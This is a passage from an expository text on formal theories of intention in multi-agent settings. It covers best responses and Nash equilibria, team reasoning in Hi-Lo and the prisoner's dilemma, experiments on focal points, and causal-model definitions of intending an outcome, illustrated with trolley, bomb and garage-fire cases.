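It can have one if Ann believes that Bob is mistaken about her. For example, Ann could be one of two types, one who intends *a* and one who intends *b*, with each type sure that Bob takes her for the other. Each type then expects to surprise Bob by doing what she intends.

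Ordinary finite games always have an equilibrium if players can randomise, but these games may not. In another of the paper's games, Bob again knows Ann's type. Ann gets 1 from *a* if Bob is not certain that she intends to play *a* without randomising, and 1 from *b* if he is certain of it. Otherwise she gets 0. If her intention leaves any chance of *b*, Bob is not certain, so she should play *a* without randomising. If she intends to play *a* without randomising, he is certain of it, so she should play *b*.

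A game can also have too many equilibria, even when only one player has a choice. In the *bravery game*, a man can be bold or timid, and he prefers to be timid unless his friends expect him to be bold. If *q* is the probability he thinks they assign to his being bold, his payoff is 2 − *q* from being bold and 3(1 − *q*) from being timid, so he prefers to be bold when *q* is above 1/2. If he intends to be timid and they know it, his payoff is 3 from being timid and 2 from being bold. If he intends to be bold and they know it, his payoff is 1 from being bold and 0 from being timid, so both intentions are equilibria.

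The intended strategy may not always be an intention. Bjorndahl and colleagues also allow it to be a type's default or stereotypical behaviour. They mention a wealthy Connecticut voter who votes Democrat although people like him typically vote Republican. Under that interpretation, his intended strategy is to vote Republican, even if he never intended to do so. In the lifting game and Hi-Lo, payoffs depend only on actions, so the distinction does not change the equilibria.

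### Two stable pairs in the lifting game

If Ann believes that Bob intends to stand still, her best response is to stand still, and the same holds for Bob. So "neither lifts" ends the regress just as well as "both lift". In the model of Grant and colleagues, one can represent the lifting game by giving each agent a recipe for lifting at a cost of 1 and a desire, worth 4, for the load to rise. Under local rationality, both agents then stand still, because lifting alone costs 1 and does not raise the load. Nash stability allows the pair in which both lift, but it does not rule out the pair in which neither does.

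Stability alone therefore doesn't determine which intention Ann should form or reveal to an observer which one she has. Her belief about Bob has to come from something else, such as an agreement or past experience. Once she has a belief, the best-response requirement usually singles out one action, but which action it is depends mostly on the belief. In this game, her best response depends only on whether her belief is above or below the 1/4 threshold. In Hi-Lo, too, two players who both play Lo meet the requirement, as in Aumann and Brandenburger's illustration, although both would prefer Hi.

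Stability also can't be a condition for having an intention. In the pub example, no pair of intentions is stable, but Ann can still set out for the pub because she thinks Bob will stay at home. Her intention is a best response to what she believes. One of them will turn out to have guessed wrong, but both still had intentions.

### Indifferent agents

If Ann thinks there is exactly a 1/4 chance that Bob will lift, lifting and standing still both give her an expected payoff of 0. Both are best responses, so the proposal permits either intention and gives her no reason to form one rather than the other.

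In the equilibrium where both agents randomise, each agent's two actions are equally good responses, so Ann has no reason to lift with probability 1/4 either. In Aumann and Brandenburger's interpretation, each agent settles on a definite action, and the 1/4 is the probability Ann assigns to Bob's lifting. This removes part of the difficulty, because we no longer have to explain why Bob would aim to lift one time in four. But whichever action he settles on, the other would have been just as good a response, and any of the four profiles may result.

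Although an exact tie at 1/4 is rare, other ties are common. If both labels in Hi-Lo had a payoff of 1 and Ann had no idea which one Bob would pick, she would be indifferent between them. Bratman's planning theory handles such cases well, because once his traveller has picked the coast, her intention guides her even though the coast is no better than before. A comparison of payoffs gives the same result before and after she decides, so it cannot show that she has decided.

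Jamroga and colleagues can represent an agent who has not decided, because their strategies may allow several actions at one stage. They take this to mean either that the agent does not know what she will do or that an observer has only partial information about her intentions. Neither interpretation gives a way to choose between tied actions.

### An action without an aim

In *Intentions in Interaction*, Rodenhäuser distinguishes intentions to act from intentions to achieve, much as van Hees and Roy distinguish action intentions from outcome intentions. A best response determines only the intention to act. Suppose raising the load is worth 4 to Ann. Carol doesn't care about the load, but straining side by side with Bob is worth 4 to her. Lifting lowers each woman's payoff by 1. Ann and Carol have identical payoff tables, and therefore the same best responses to any belief about what Bob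 will do, but only Ann intends the load to rise.

The recipes of Grant and colleagues do not fill this gap, although each one includes a result. The result must be something the action itself brings about, and Ann's lifting alone does not raise the load. The result in her recipe can only be something like "Ann's end is supported". The load's rise appears among the desires that both agents' intentions satisfy together, but not all of those desires are aims. For example, when the owner goes on holiday and her employee recovers, the open office adds to her benefit, but she does not go away in order to keep it open.

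Jamroga and colleagues define an agent's *goal* as something her intended strategy guarantees whatever the other agents do, unless it was bound to happen anyway. This is close to Werner's definition of planning and fails in the same case, since an agent who lifts has no goal about where the load ends up. They call their definition preliminary because unwelcome consequences that the strategy makes inevitable also qualify as goals.

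*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines evidence of intention for an agent with perfect knowledge of its environment. The agent's policy is evidence that it intends to reach a set of states if no other policy under comparison makes reaching it more likely, even if the policy doesn't guarantee it. One can apply this definition to Ann by treating Bob as part of her environment. If he may or may not lift, her lifting maximizes both the probability that the load rises and the probability that she lifts alone and loses 1. Her action therefore counts as evidence for both intentions, and distinguishing them requires knowing her preferences.

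In Hi-Lo, a player's best response may not be the one most likely to succeed in the ordinary sense of matching the other player's choice. If Ann thinks Bob will play Hi with probability 0.4, her expected payoff is 0.8 from Hi and 0.6 from Lo, so she plays Hi. She does this even though Lo has a 0.6 probability of matching Bob's choice and Hi has only 0.4. Her choice is evidence that she aims for both of them to play Hi, not just for a match.

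Intentions that are best responses to each other are even weaker evidence of a common aim. Gold and Sugden use a game in which two people want the same resource. If both play dove, they share it and get 2 each. If one plays hawk and the other dove, the hawk takes it all and gets 3, while the dove gets 0. Two hawks fight and get −5 each. In one equilibrium, the first player intends hawk because she expects dove, and the second intends dove because he expects hawk. Each intention is a best response to the other, but the second player would much rather share. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, makes a similar point about a stranger walking beside you down Fifth Avenue. You each adjust to the other's pace to avoid colliding, and this may be common knowledge between you, but you are not walking together. Gold and Sugden conclude that one should look for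 the difference in the reasoning by which people form their intentions.

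## Intentions aimed at the best joint action profile

In Hi-Lo, it seems obvious that Ann should play Hi, and that she would do so in order for both of them to play it. Under the best-response requirement, she can rationally intend this only if she already assigns a probability of at least 1/3 to Bob playing Hi. On other accounts, Ann first works out which whole action profile is best, then intends her part in it. To do this she needs a ranking of the profiles, and she could use any of several.

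### Three readings of "best"

The "best" profile could mean any of the following:

- the profile that one particular agent likes most
- the profile with the highest total payoff
- a profile that is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other profile is better for everyone

In the lifting game, only "both lift" fits any of these descriptions, and in Hi-Lo, only "both play Hi" does. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, different profiles fit different descriptions. Suppose Ann and Bob each start with 1 and choose whether to help the other. Helping takes 1 from the helper and gives the other person 3.

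| | Bob helps | Bob does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann helps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Ann does not help** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Ann and Bob each get 1 more by not helping, whatever the other does. Not helping is therefore each agent's best response to any belief about the other's choice, so the only Nash equilibrium is the profile in which neither helps.

| Ranking | Profile selected | Ann's action in it |
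|---|---|---|
| Ann's preferences | only Bob helps | not help |
| Bob's preferences | only Ann helps | help |
| Total payoff | both help (total 6) | help |
| Pareto efficiency | any profile except "neither helps" | either |
| Best responses on both sides | neither helps | not help |

In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann's best response is to defect, which is also what she does in her favourite profile, but that profile requires Bob to cooperate. Pareto efficiency rules out only the equilibrium, in which both defect, so it leaves both of Ann's actions open. Roy uses a stronger condition, calling a profile strictly Pareto-optimal if every agent prefers it to every other profile. Such a profile exists in Hi-Lo but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

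Ranking profiles by their total payoff requires assuming that one unit of Ann's payoff is comparable with one unit of Bob's. Multiplying all of Bob's payoffs by 10 doesn't change his preferences, his best responses or which profiles are Pareto-efficient. But the total is now 33 if both help and 40 if only Ann does, so a different profile has the highest total.

### Why a favourite profile is only a wish

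An agent need not intend the profile she likes most. In the prisoner's dilemma, Ann most likes the profile in which Bob helps her and she does nothing for him. She would be glad if he helped, but he has the same reason not to help as she has. She therefore expects him not to, and her choice does not depend on his helping.

The mistake is easier to see in the lifting game. If Ann thinks there is a 10% chance that Bob will lift, her expected payoff from lifting is −0.6, so she stands still. Her favourite profile is still the one in which both lift, so under the proposed definition, she intends the load to rise even though she deliberately does what keeps it down. She can wish that it would rise whatever she decides to do, but an intention would commit her to doing something about it.

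Roy describes a game in which each agent's favourite profile gives that agent a payoff of 7 and the other agent nothing. That profile occurs only if the other agent plays a strictly dominated action. If both agents intended their favourite profiles, each would be relying on the other to act foolishly. Roy concludes that an agent should use her preferences to choose only among results she can reasonably expect.

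### Why best responses do not select Hi

Game theorists commonly narrow down a game by looking for Nash equilibria or by deleting dominated actions. Neither method removes Lo. If both players choose Lo, that is also an equilibrium, and Lo is not even *weakly dominated*. Weak dominance would require Hi to do at least as well as Lo against each of Bob's actions, but Hi does worse if he plays Lo. Yet in the experiments Roy mentions, collected by Michael Bacharach, people overwhelmingly choose Hi, and their choice does not look like a lucky mistake.

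Martin Hollis and Robert Sugden object to simply adding a rule that players should choose the equilibrium that is better for everyone. They argue that this is a principle of rationality only for players who already see themselves as a team. Ann, thinking as an individual, wants to know what Bob will do. She can predict his choice from their shared preference for meeting at Hi only if he follows the rule, and he has reason to follow it only if he expects her to.

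Roy sets out Bacharach's classification of attempts to explain why people play Hi. Some theorists change the game, for example by letting the players signal beforehand or play repeatedly. But Hi also seems right for two strangers who play once, in silence. Others attribute simplified reasoning to the players. In the *Stackelberg heuristic*, which Andrew Colman and Bacharach proposed, each player chooses as if the other could foresee her choice and would respond optimally. Ann then expects 2 from Hi and 1 from Lo, so she plays Hi. Roy objects that she has no grounds for this assumption, since Bob cannot deduce her choice from the payoffs. The remaining approach is to revise the theory of rational choice, as team reasoning and Roy's proposal do.

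### Team reasoning

Bacharach, Sugden and Natalie Gold developed the theory of *team reasoning*. An agent who reasons in this way asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what I expect of the others?". Ann's reasoning has five steps:

1. She regards herself and Bob as a group that has a ranking of the profiles.
2. She considers every profile the two of them could produce.
3. She finds the one that ranks highest for the group.
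4. She identifies her own action in that profile.
5. She intends that action as her part in the profile.

In Hi-Lo, the group's best profile is "both play Hi", so Ann intends to play Hi. If Bob reasons in the same way, he does too. Ann can form this intention without predicting Bob's choice, so the regress of expectations never starts. By the same reasoning, she intends to lift in the lifting game. In the prisoner's dilemma, she intends to help if the group ranks profiles by total payoff, although helping is never her best response.

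The result depends on where the group's ranking comes from. Bacharach suggested a Paretian criterion, which ranks one profile above another if it is better for some members and worse for none. This is enough to identify the best profile in Hi-Lo, but in the prisoner's dilemma it leaves three of the four profiles unranked against each other. Sugden relies on mutual advantage. If we measure advantage from the profile in which neither player helps, mutual help is the only profile that leaves both better off.

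If Ann uses team reasoning, she intends to play Hi *as her part in both playing Hi*. Someone who plays Hi because she is 90% sure that Bob will play it does the same thing for a different reason, and she would switch to Lo if she came to think that Bob would probably play Lo. A team reasoner, at least in the basic version of the theory, would reconsider if she discovered a better profile for the group or stopped regarding Bob as a member of it. Gold and Sugden's hawk and dove players have no such intention, because neither chose an action as a part in what was best for both.

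Tamminga and Hindriks draw a similar distinction for obligations. A group may have an obligation that none of its members has individually, but each member has a *member obligation* to help ensure that the group fulfils it. Similarly, Ann can intend to do her part as a member without intending to secure the whole profile by herself.

The basic version can be costly. If Bob never considers what is best for the two of them and stands still, Ann loses 1 by lifting as her part. A more careful team reasoner can include this risk in the question she asks. Suppose that in Hi-Lo each player reasons as a member of the group with probability *w*, independently of the other, and otherwise plays Lo. The group then needs a rule for those who do reason as members:

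- If the rule is "play Hi", both get 2 when both follow it and 1 when neither does, so each expects 2*w*² + (1 − *w*)² = 3*w*² − 2*w* + 1.
- If the rule is "play Lo", everyone plays Lo and gets 1.

"Play Hi" is the better rule only if *w* is above 2/3. An individual who thinks Bob will play Hi with probability 1/2 does best by playing Hi, which gives her an expected payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. But if *w* is 1/2, the group does better with the rule "Play Lo", which gives each member 1 instead of 0.75. Team reasoning therefore differs from best-response reasoning with more optimistic beliefs, because a team reasoner evaluates a rule for both players instead of taking Bob's choice as given.

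### Coordination without a group's point of view

Roy explains the choice of Hi by each agent's own preferences and intentions, without a ranking for the group. He starts with a standard for what an agent can reasonably expect, such as Nash equilibrium, and calls the outcomes that meet it *feasible*. An agent's intentions are *payoff-compatible* if her end contains only outcomes that she likes best among the feasible ones.

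In Hi-Lo, the feasible outcomes are the match on Hi and the match on Lo. Ann and Bob both prefer the match on Hi, so each has the end that both play Hi. If each then chooses an action that can lead to that end, both play Hi. Similarly, the feasible outcomes in the lifting game are that both agents lift and that neither does. Both prefer the first, so both lift.

This result does not require either agent to know anything about the other's intentions. Ann may suspect that Bob will play Lo and still play Hi because of what she intends. They succeed, but she had no justification for expecting to. Roy therefore also considers agents who each know that the other has payoff-compatible intentions and acts on them. Ann can now work out that Bob will play Hi, which makes her own choice a best response to what she knows. This knowledge explains why each agent can justifiably expect the other to play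 Hi. Adding it cannot turn a failure into a success, because whatever an agent knows in Roy's models is already true.

Ann has what Roy's thesis calls epistemic support when she knows that if Bob knew of her intention and knew that she would act on it, he would adopt it and act on it too. Both agents can have this support and still fail to match, because the condition holds trivially when Bob does not know what Ann intends.

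One can question the requirement that Ann's intentions be payoff-compatible. Suppose she is certain that Bob will play Lo. The match on Hi is still an equilibrium, so it counts as feasible and she has to intend it. Acting on this intention gives her 0 instead of 1. Mutual knowledge excludes this belief, but only because Bob already meets the same requirement. Roy's proposal thus assumes that agents aim at the best equilibrium instead of deriving this from their preferences and beliefs. He presents it as an addition to the usual notion of rational choice, so it is more a rival to team reasoning than a defence of the orthodox theory.

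The two accounts disagree about the prisoner's dilemma. If only equilibria are feasible, then under payoff-compatibility both agents have the goal that neither helps. Team reasoners who rank outcomes by total payoff intend to help.

Roy's method also fails when the agents disagree about which feasible outcome is best, as the husband and wife in his example do about their evening out. Roy attributes this to the requirement being individualistic, since each spouse forms an end regardless of what the other intends.

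For games in general, he borrows from Bratman's conditions for shared activity. Two agents coordinate if they intend the same goal, their ends overlap, and their intentions are *effectively convergent*, meaning that if the other conditions hold, the profile the agents actually play achieves the goal. This comes close to assuming the success that the account should explain. The conditions describe agents who have coordinated, but they don't show how two people who choose separately would come to coordinate.

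### When several profiles are equally good

When several profiles tie for best, team reasoning doesn't determine which one the agents should aim for. Suppose an alarm goes off in a building with a north and a south staircase. Ann and Bob each have time to check one staircase and cannot contact each other. Each gets 2 if they check different staircases and 0 if they check the same one.

| | Bob checks north | Bob checks south |
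|---|---|---|
| **Ann checks north** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Ann checks south** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |

There are two best profiles, whether we go by the total or by either agent's preferences. If Ann and Bob both go north, each does their part in a different one of these profiles, but they meet on the same staircase and leave the other unchecked. Two of the four ways to combine such "optimal parts" fail. Ann can follow team reasoning until she has to find *the* profile that ranks highest, and then she cannot continue.

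In *Collective obligations, group plans and individual actions*, Tamminga and Duijf (2017) study groups that deal with such problems by designing and publicly adopting a plan. The members want to fulfil a collective obligation, so their individual actions must together form a group action that fulfils it. Tamminga and Duijf characterise the conditions under which a group plan successfully coordinates these actions.

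The central difficulty is easy to see for a plan that states which actions each member may take. If each member is free to pick any permitted action, the plan is sure to succeed only if *every* combination of permitted actions is one of the best profiles. Three plans for the staircases illustrate this:

- "Each of you may check either staircase, but make sure that both get checked" fails. It permits each person both actions, and two of the four combinations leave a staircase unchecked.
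- "Ann checks north and Bob checks south" succeeds, because it permits only one combination.
- "Ann checks north by whichever corridor she likes, and Bob checks south" also succeeds if there are two equally good corridors. It permits two combinations, and both are best.

So a successful plan need not settle every detail. It has to settle those on which one member's right choice depends on another's.

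Tamminga and Duijf also study how publicly adopting a plan changes the context in which each member decides. In the staircase game, it changes what the members can expect of each other. Before there is a plan, Ann may think that Bob is equally likely to go either way, so she expects a payoff of 1 from either staircase. Suppose they then publicly adopt the plan for Ann to go north and Bob to go south, and let *r* be the probability she gives to Bob's following it. Her expected payoff is now 2*r* from going north and 2(1 − *r*) from going south, or 1.8 and 0.2 if *r* is 0.9.

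A plan that Ann made privately would not have this effect. Bob would still be as likely to go north as south, so she would have no more reason to follow her plan than the reverse. Making the plan public also makes her intention more definite, because she now checks the north staircase as her part in one particular profile instead of guessing between two.

Adopting a plan does not change the payoffs, however. Even if Ann and Bob adopt the plan that both help in the prisoner's dilemma, and Ann is sure that Bob will keep to it, she would still get 4 instead of 3 by not helping. The plan will therefore work only if she cares about the group's goal or about keeping her word. Adopting a plan can also make a poor one stable, as when the players in Hi-Lo publicly agree to play Lo and trust each other to do so.

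### Experiments with people

Most people choose Hi, but this is weak evidence for team reasoning because simpler kinds of reasoning lead to the same choice. *Cognitive hierarchy theory* supposes that people think different numbers of steps ahead. Some follow their first inclination, and others choose the best response to players they assume think fewer steps ahead. If Ann thinks Bob will pick a label at random, her expected payoff is 1 from Hi and 0.5 from Lo, so she plays Hi without considering the group.

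To tell the theories apart, researchers need games in which the theories predict different choices. Suppose two players have to pick the same one of three discs. Each player gets 10 if they match on either of two discs, and 9 if they match on the third. The players see the discs in different arrangements and have no way to refer to one of the 10s rather than the other.

The best response to a partner who picks at random is a disc worth 10, which has an expected payoff of 10/3, compared with 3 for the disc worth 9. Thinking another step ahead doesn't change the choice, because a partner who picks a 10 will never match on the 9. But if both players follow the rule "pick a 10", they match only half the time, for an expected payoff of 5. A team reasoner therefore picks the 9, because there is only one such disc and two players who follow that rule always match and get 9.

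In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) ran two experiments comparing team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory in coordination games that people played only once. A *focal point* is an option that stands out, so players can coordinate by choosing it. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning, and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. They also gave participants questionnaires, and concluded that how people reason depends on the context of the decision.

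A later study, *Focal Points Revisited* (2017), tested team reasoning against the simpler hypothesis that people respond optimally as if their partner chose at random. It used new games in which the two hypotheses predict different choices. The most common behaviour fitted team reasoning and was inconsistent with the alternative, although participants differed in ways that neither hypothesis explained. In harder coordination tasks, some participants seemed to respond as if their partner chose at random, but this behaviour was a minor part of the data.

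*Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) reports two experiments that went beyond pure coordination. The first used lifelike stories and the second used abstract games. In both, most participants preferred the strategies that team reasoning recommends. A published comment, *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, objects to the first experiment, which used *decomposable* games. In such a game, each player's action contributes a fixed amount to both payoffs, whatever the other player does.

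The prisoner's dilemma above is decomposable, since helping always lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other person's by 3. Someone who values another person's payoff as much as her own will help because 3 is more than 1. She can decide this without thinking about a joint profile, so we cannot infer from her choice that she thought about one. The second experiment avoided this problem, and its results fitted team reasoning better than the hypothesis that people choose equilibrium strategies. According to the comment, the most credible explanation is that some participants were team reasoners, while others behaved as cognitive hierarchy theory predicts.

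Another explanation of the same results is that people treat their own choice as evidence of what others will choose. If Ann assumes that Bob will do whatever she does, she compares payoffs of 2 and 1 in Hi-Lo and plays Hi. In the prisoner's dilemma, she compares payoffs of 3 and 1 and helps. Colman and colleagues replied in *Team reasoning and collective rationality* (2008) that this could explain their findings but fails in simple games where the best profile is asymmetric.

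A variant of the staircase game shows the problem. Ann is nearer the north staircase and Bob is nearer the south one, so both get 3 if each checks the nearer staircase and 2 if each checks the farther one. Ann's sensible choice is to go north. But if she expects Bob to do whatever she does, she expects 0 from either staircase and has no reason to prefer one, whereas a team reasoner in her position would go north.

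In *Team reasoning*, Colman and Gold (2017) review the theory and propose that people are *sometimes* motivated to maximise a group's collective payoff. The experiments support this cautious claim, but not the assumption that anyone who plays Hi must have formed her intention by asking what "we" should do.

### Whether different payoffs could explain the same choices

Perhaps people who cooperate reason as individuals but care about more than their own gains. To represent this, one can transform the payoffs. One replaces the numbers in the table with others that include everything that motivates the agent, and then applies ordinary best-response reasoning. Team-reasoning theorists have claimed that no credible transformation can explain the choice of Hi. Duijf examined this claim in 2021 and began with three familiar transformations, all of which fail in Hi-Lo:

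- *Concern for the other's payoff.* Suppose Ann maximizes a weighted sum of both payoffs. The two players always get the same amount in Hi-Lo, so this only multiplies her payoffs by a constant. If the constant is positive, both playing Lo is still an equilibrium. If it is negative, both playing Hi no longer is. If it is zero, she is indifferent between all profiles.
- *Dislike of inequality.* No profile gives one player more than the other, so nothing changes.
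- *Reciprocity.* Suppose people are willing to make sacrifices to reward kindness and punish unkindness. If both play Lo, each already gives the other the most that the other could get by playing Lo. Neither has been unkind, and neither could help the other by switching alone.

Duijf then constructs a transformation that does work. It represents someone who cares about the group actions in which she takes part. Her new payoff is

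*γ* · (her own payoff) + *δ* · (the highest group value that her action leaves possible)

where *γ* and *δ* are weights of at least 0. Suppose the group's value is the total payoff. In Hi-Lo, playing Hi leaves a total of 4 possible, whereas playing Lo leaves a total of at most 2. Ann's new payoffs are as follows.

| | Bob plays Hi | Bob plays Lo |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Hi** | 2*γ* + 4*δ* | 4*δ* |
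| **Ann plays Lo** | 2*δ* | *γ* + 2*δ* |

If 2*δ* is greater than *γ*, Hi is better for Ann whatever Bob does, and the equilibrium in which both play Lo disappears. The transformation can also explain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Helping lowers Ann's payoff by 1 but raises the highest possible total from 4 to 6, so she helps if 2*δ* is greater than *γ*.

Duijf proves a more general result for groups that include all the agents and have a single best profile. If the agents care only about the group actions they take part in (*γ* = 0), the best profile is the only Nash equilibrium. In these cases, an observer who sees only people's choices cannot tell whether they are team reasoners or individuals with this motivation. The transformation has the advantage that its weights can also represent people who care partly about the group and partly about themselves.

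Duijf's transformation still uses the group's ranking of the profiles. He leaves open whether an agent can obtain that ranking without team reasoning. If not, the transformation does not fully replace team reasoning.

Ann also has different aims under the two explanations. When 2*δ* is greater than *γ*, she prefers a mismatch in which she played Hi, her part in the best profile, to a match on Lo, the second-best profile. The mismatch is worth 4*δ* to her and the match is worth *γ* + 2*δ*. A team reasoner prefers the match on Lo, since the group gets a total of 2 from it and nothing from a mismatch.

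The difference is even greater in the lifting game. Lifting leaves a total of 6 possible, while standing still leaves at most 0. If 6*δ* is greater than *γ*, an agent with Duijf's motivation would rather have lifted alone than have both stand still. A team reasoner would rather both had stood still, because lifting alone is a failed attempt to raise the load.

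## Testing intention by guaranteeing the outcome

A team reasoner and an agent with Duijf's motivation may both lift, but with different aims. We can tell them apart using a test from causal definitions of intention. If an agent would no longer act once an outcome was guaranteed even if she did nothing, she was acting to get that outcome.

The guarantee is an imagined change to the agent's situation. She need not be able to secure the outcome herself, so the test can also apply to agents who cannot plan it in Werner's sense.

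### Causal models with one deciding agent

A *causal model* represents a situation with variables and equations. A *setting* assigns a value to each variable that is determined outside the model. Every other variable except the agent's action has an equation that computes its value from its causes. No variable causes itself, directly or indirectly, so the setting and the action together determine all the other variables.

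In the trolley problem, a standard case in ethics, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever. Pulling it sends the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one man. Let *A* be 1 if the agent pulls the lever and 0 otherwise. Let *F* be 1 if the five die and *S* be 1 if the man on the side track dies. The equations are *F* = 1 − *A* and *S* = *A*.

An *intervention* replaces one equation with a value we choose and leaves the others unchanged. If we set *S* to 0 while the agent pulls the lever, the trolley takes the side track but the man survives. She would still pull the lever in that case, which suggests that she was not aiming at his death.

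The agent also has a probability for each setting and a payoff for each complete assignment of values. As before, EU(*a*) is her expected payoff from action *a*.

### Intending to affect a variable

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, first define what it means to intend an action. An agent who does *a* intended to do it if she had at least one alternative and no alternative had a higher expected payoff. They apply this definition to Donald Davidson's climber, who could save himself by letting go of the rope that holds his companion. The thought upsets him so much that he lets go by accident. In their view, he had no alternative at that moment, so he did not intend to let go.

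Their rough idea is that an agent intends an outcome if she would not have acted had her action made no difference to it. This fails when she has more than one reason that would be enough on its own. In one example, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella will have lunch, and he wants both of them dead. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella, and if Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The rough idea therefore wrongly implies that he intends neither death.

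The formal definition therefore considers sets of variables. Let EU(*a*′; *Y*[*a*]) be the expected payoff from *a*′ when an intervention gives the variables in *Y* the values they would have had under *a*. An agent *intends to affect* the variables in *O* by doing *a* if some set *Y* that includes *O* meets two conditions:

- *Sufficiency*: EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′; *Y*[*a*]) for at least one action *a*′ in a *reference set* REF(*a*), which contains the alternatives we compare with *a*.
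- *Minimality*: no strict subset of *Y* meets the sufficiency condition.

If the variables in *Y* were guaranteed to take the values they take under *a*, some alternative would be at least as good as *a*. Guaranteeing only some of those variables would not be enough to make any alternative as good.

In the example, each death is worth 50 to Louis and going to jail is worth −200. Suppose planting the bomb carries a 5% risk of jail. His expected utility from planting it is then 50 + 50 − 10 = 90. If he doesn't plant it, he gets 50 when one death is guaranteed and 100 when both are. Not planting the bomb is at least as good as planting it only when both deaths are guaranteed, so he intends to affect whether each of them dies. In another version, Rufus's death is worth 100 and Sibella's is worth nothing. Guaranteeing Rufus's death is then enough, and minimality excludes Sibella's from the set.

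### Which alternatives to compare

Putting every other action in the reference set can go wrong. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show why with a philanthropist, Daniel, who gains 1 for each school or clinic he supports and loses 1 for running any programme.

| Option | Schools | Clinics | Daniel's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme 1 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Programme 2 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

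Daniel chooses programme 1, presumably intending to help both schools and clinics. But if five schools were guaranteed, he could switch to programme 2 and get 5 + 5 − 1 = 9. Guaranteeing the schools is therefore sufficient, but guaranteeing the four clinics is not. If the reference set contains both alternatives, the test implies that he intends to affect only the schools. If doing nothing is the only alternative in the set, it gets him 5 with the schools guaranteed, 4 with the clinics and 9 with both. The test then correctly implies that he intends to affect both.

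The choice of alternatives can also depend on what an observer wants explained. Suppose a man takes a job that pays 1,000 dollars and impresses his girlfriend, when a second job would pay the same but please his parents instead. Compared with not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. Compared with taking the second job, he intends only to impress her, because he would have earned the money anyway. The first comparison explains why he works and the second explains why he took this job, so the two results are consistent.

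Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest that the alternatives include a default action, often doing nothing, and perhaps the action that society regards as right. They accept that people may disagree about which alternatives to include. A claim about what an agent intends is therefore incomplete until we say which alternatives it assumes.

### From a variable to one of its values

Knowing which variable an agent intends to affect does not tell us which value she is aiming at. A surgeon removes part of a cancer patient's lung because nothing else could save him, and the patient dies. She intended to affect whether he lived, but she did not intend his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner say that an agent *intends to bring about* *O* = *o* by doing *a* if:

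- she intends to affect *O* by doing *a*
- she gives a positive probability to *a* leading to *o*
- setting *O* to *o* has at least as high an expected payoff as setting it to any other value she thinks *a* might produce.

The surgeon meets these conditions for the patient's recovery, and a lottery player meets them for winning the top prize. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that it is more natural to say the player "hopes" to win than "intends" to. They add that someone who hopes may be aiming at any reasonably good result, not just the best one.

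The result can also depend on which variables the model contains. In the loop version of the trolley problem, the side track rejoins the main one, and the trolley stops before reaching the five only because it hits the man. If the model has separate variables for hitting him and for his death, the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him. If it has only a variable for his death, and his death stops the trolley, she intends his death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider the simpler model appropriate for someone who cannot imagine hitting him without killing him.

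Minimality creates a similar difficulty in the case of a student who studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job. The grades and the job are worth 10 each to her, and the effort of studying subtracts 1, so studying gives her 19. If good grades were guaranteed, the job would follow and she would get 20 without studying. If only the job were guaranteed, she would get 10 without studying. So she intends to affect her grades but not whether she gets a job, although she values both equally. This can be fixed by assigning the 10 for grades to a sense of accomplishment that they produce. That feeling and the job then form a minimal sufficient set, so the job counts as intended.

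### Guaranteeing one outcome, several, or only some of the time

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) builds on the notion of intending to affect a variable but defines intention directly for outcomes. It develops this definition in three steps.

An agent intends to cause an outcome with her action if another action would be just as good for her as the one she took, were it guaranteed to cause that outcome too. For example, someone who waters her plants would not bother if they were sure to grow anyway, so she intends to make them grow.

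A woman gives to charity because she wants to help people, look good to her friends and get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 4 to her and the donation costs 7, so no single benefit would persuade her to give. Donating gives her 12 − 7 = 5. If she keeps her money, she gets 4 when one benefit is guaranteed and 8 when two are. She would therefore still donate if one benefit were guaranteed, but not if two were, so any two form a minimal sufficient set. She intends all three because each belongs to such a set. The charity also sends her a newsletter, which is worth nothing to her and belongs to no minimal sufficient set, so she does not intend to receive it.

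*Outcomes in particular settings.* A spy signals the positions of minefields so that enemy submarines will sail into them. He intends to send them east or west, whichever way the minefield lies. Sometimes the signal fails and a submarine picks a direction at random. If it enters the minefield, the spy did not intentionally cause this, because it would have happened whatever he signalled. The definition therefore guarantees an outcome only in a chosen set of settings, and this set must be minimal too.

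We can try this last step on a one-agent version of the lifting game, in which a winch that works half the time replaces Bob. Ann then expects 1 from lifting, as she did when she gave Bob an even chance. If the load were guaranteed to rise whenever the winch works, she could stand still and expect 2. So she intends to make the load rise in the cases where the winch works. When the winch fails, the load stays down whatever she does, so guaranteeing that it stays down would change nothing. She therefore does not intend to strain at the load without moving it, even if this is the more likely result.

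### The garage fire

In another of Ward and colleagues' examples, an arsonist burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbour's car. He knows that the car will burn, but he does not set the fire for that reason.

Suppose, for illustration, that the insurance money is worth 10 to him, the loss of his garage −4, and the destruction of his neighbour's car −1, because he likes his neighbour. Setting the fire gives him 10 − 4 − 1 = 5, and leaving the garage alone gives him 0. Now suppose he leaves it alone, but an intervention guarantees some of the results the fire would have had.

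| Guaranteed without his setting a fire | His payoff | At least 5? | Intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's destruction | −1 | no | no |
| The insurance money | 10 | yes | yes |
| The insurance money and the car's destruction | 9 | yes | not as a pair, since the money is enough |
| The garage's destruction, after which the insurer pays | 10 − 4 = 6 | yes | yes, as a means |

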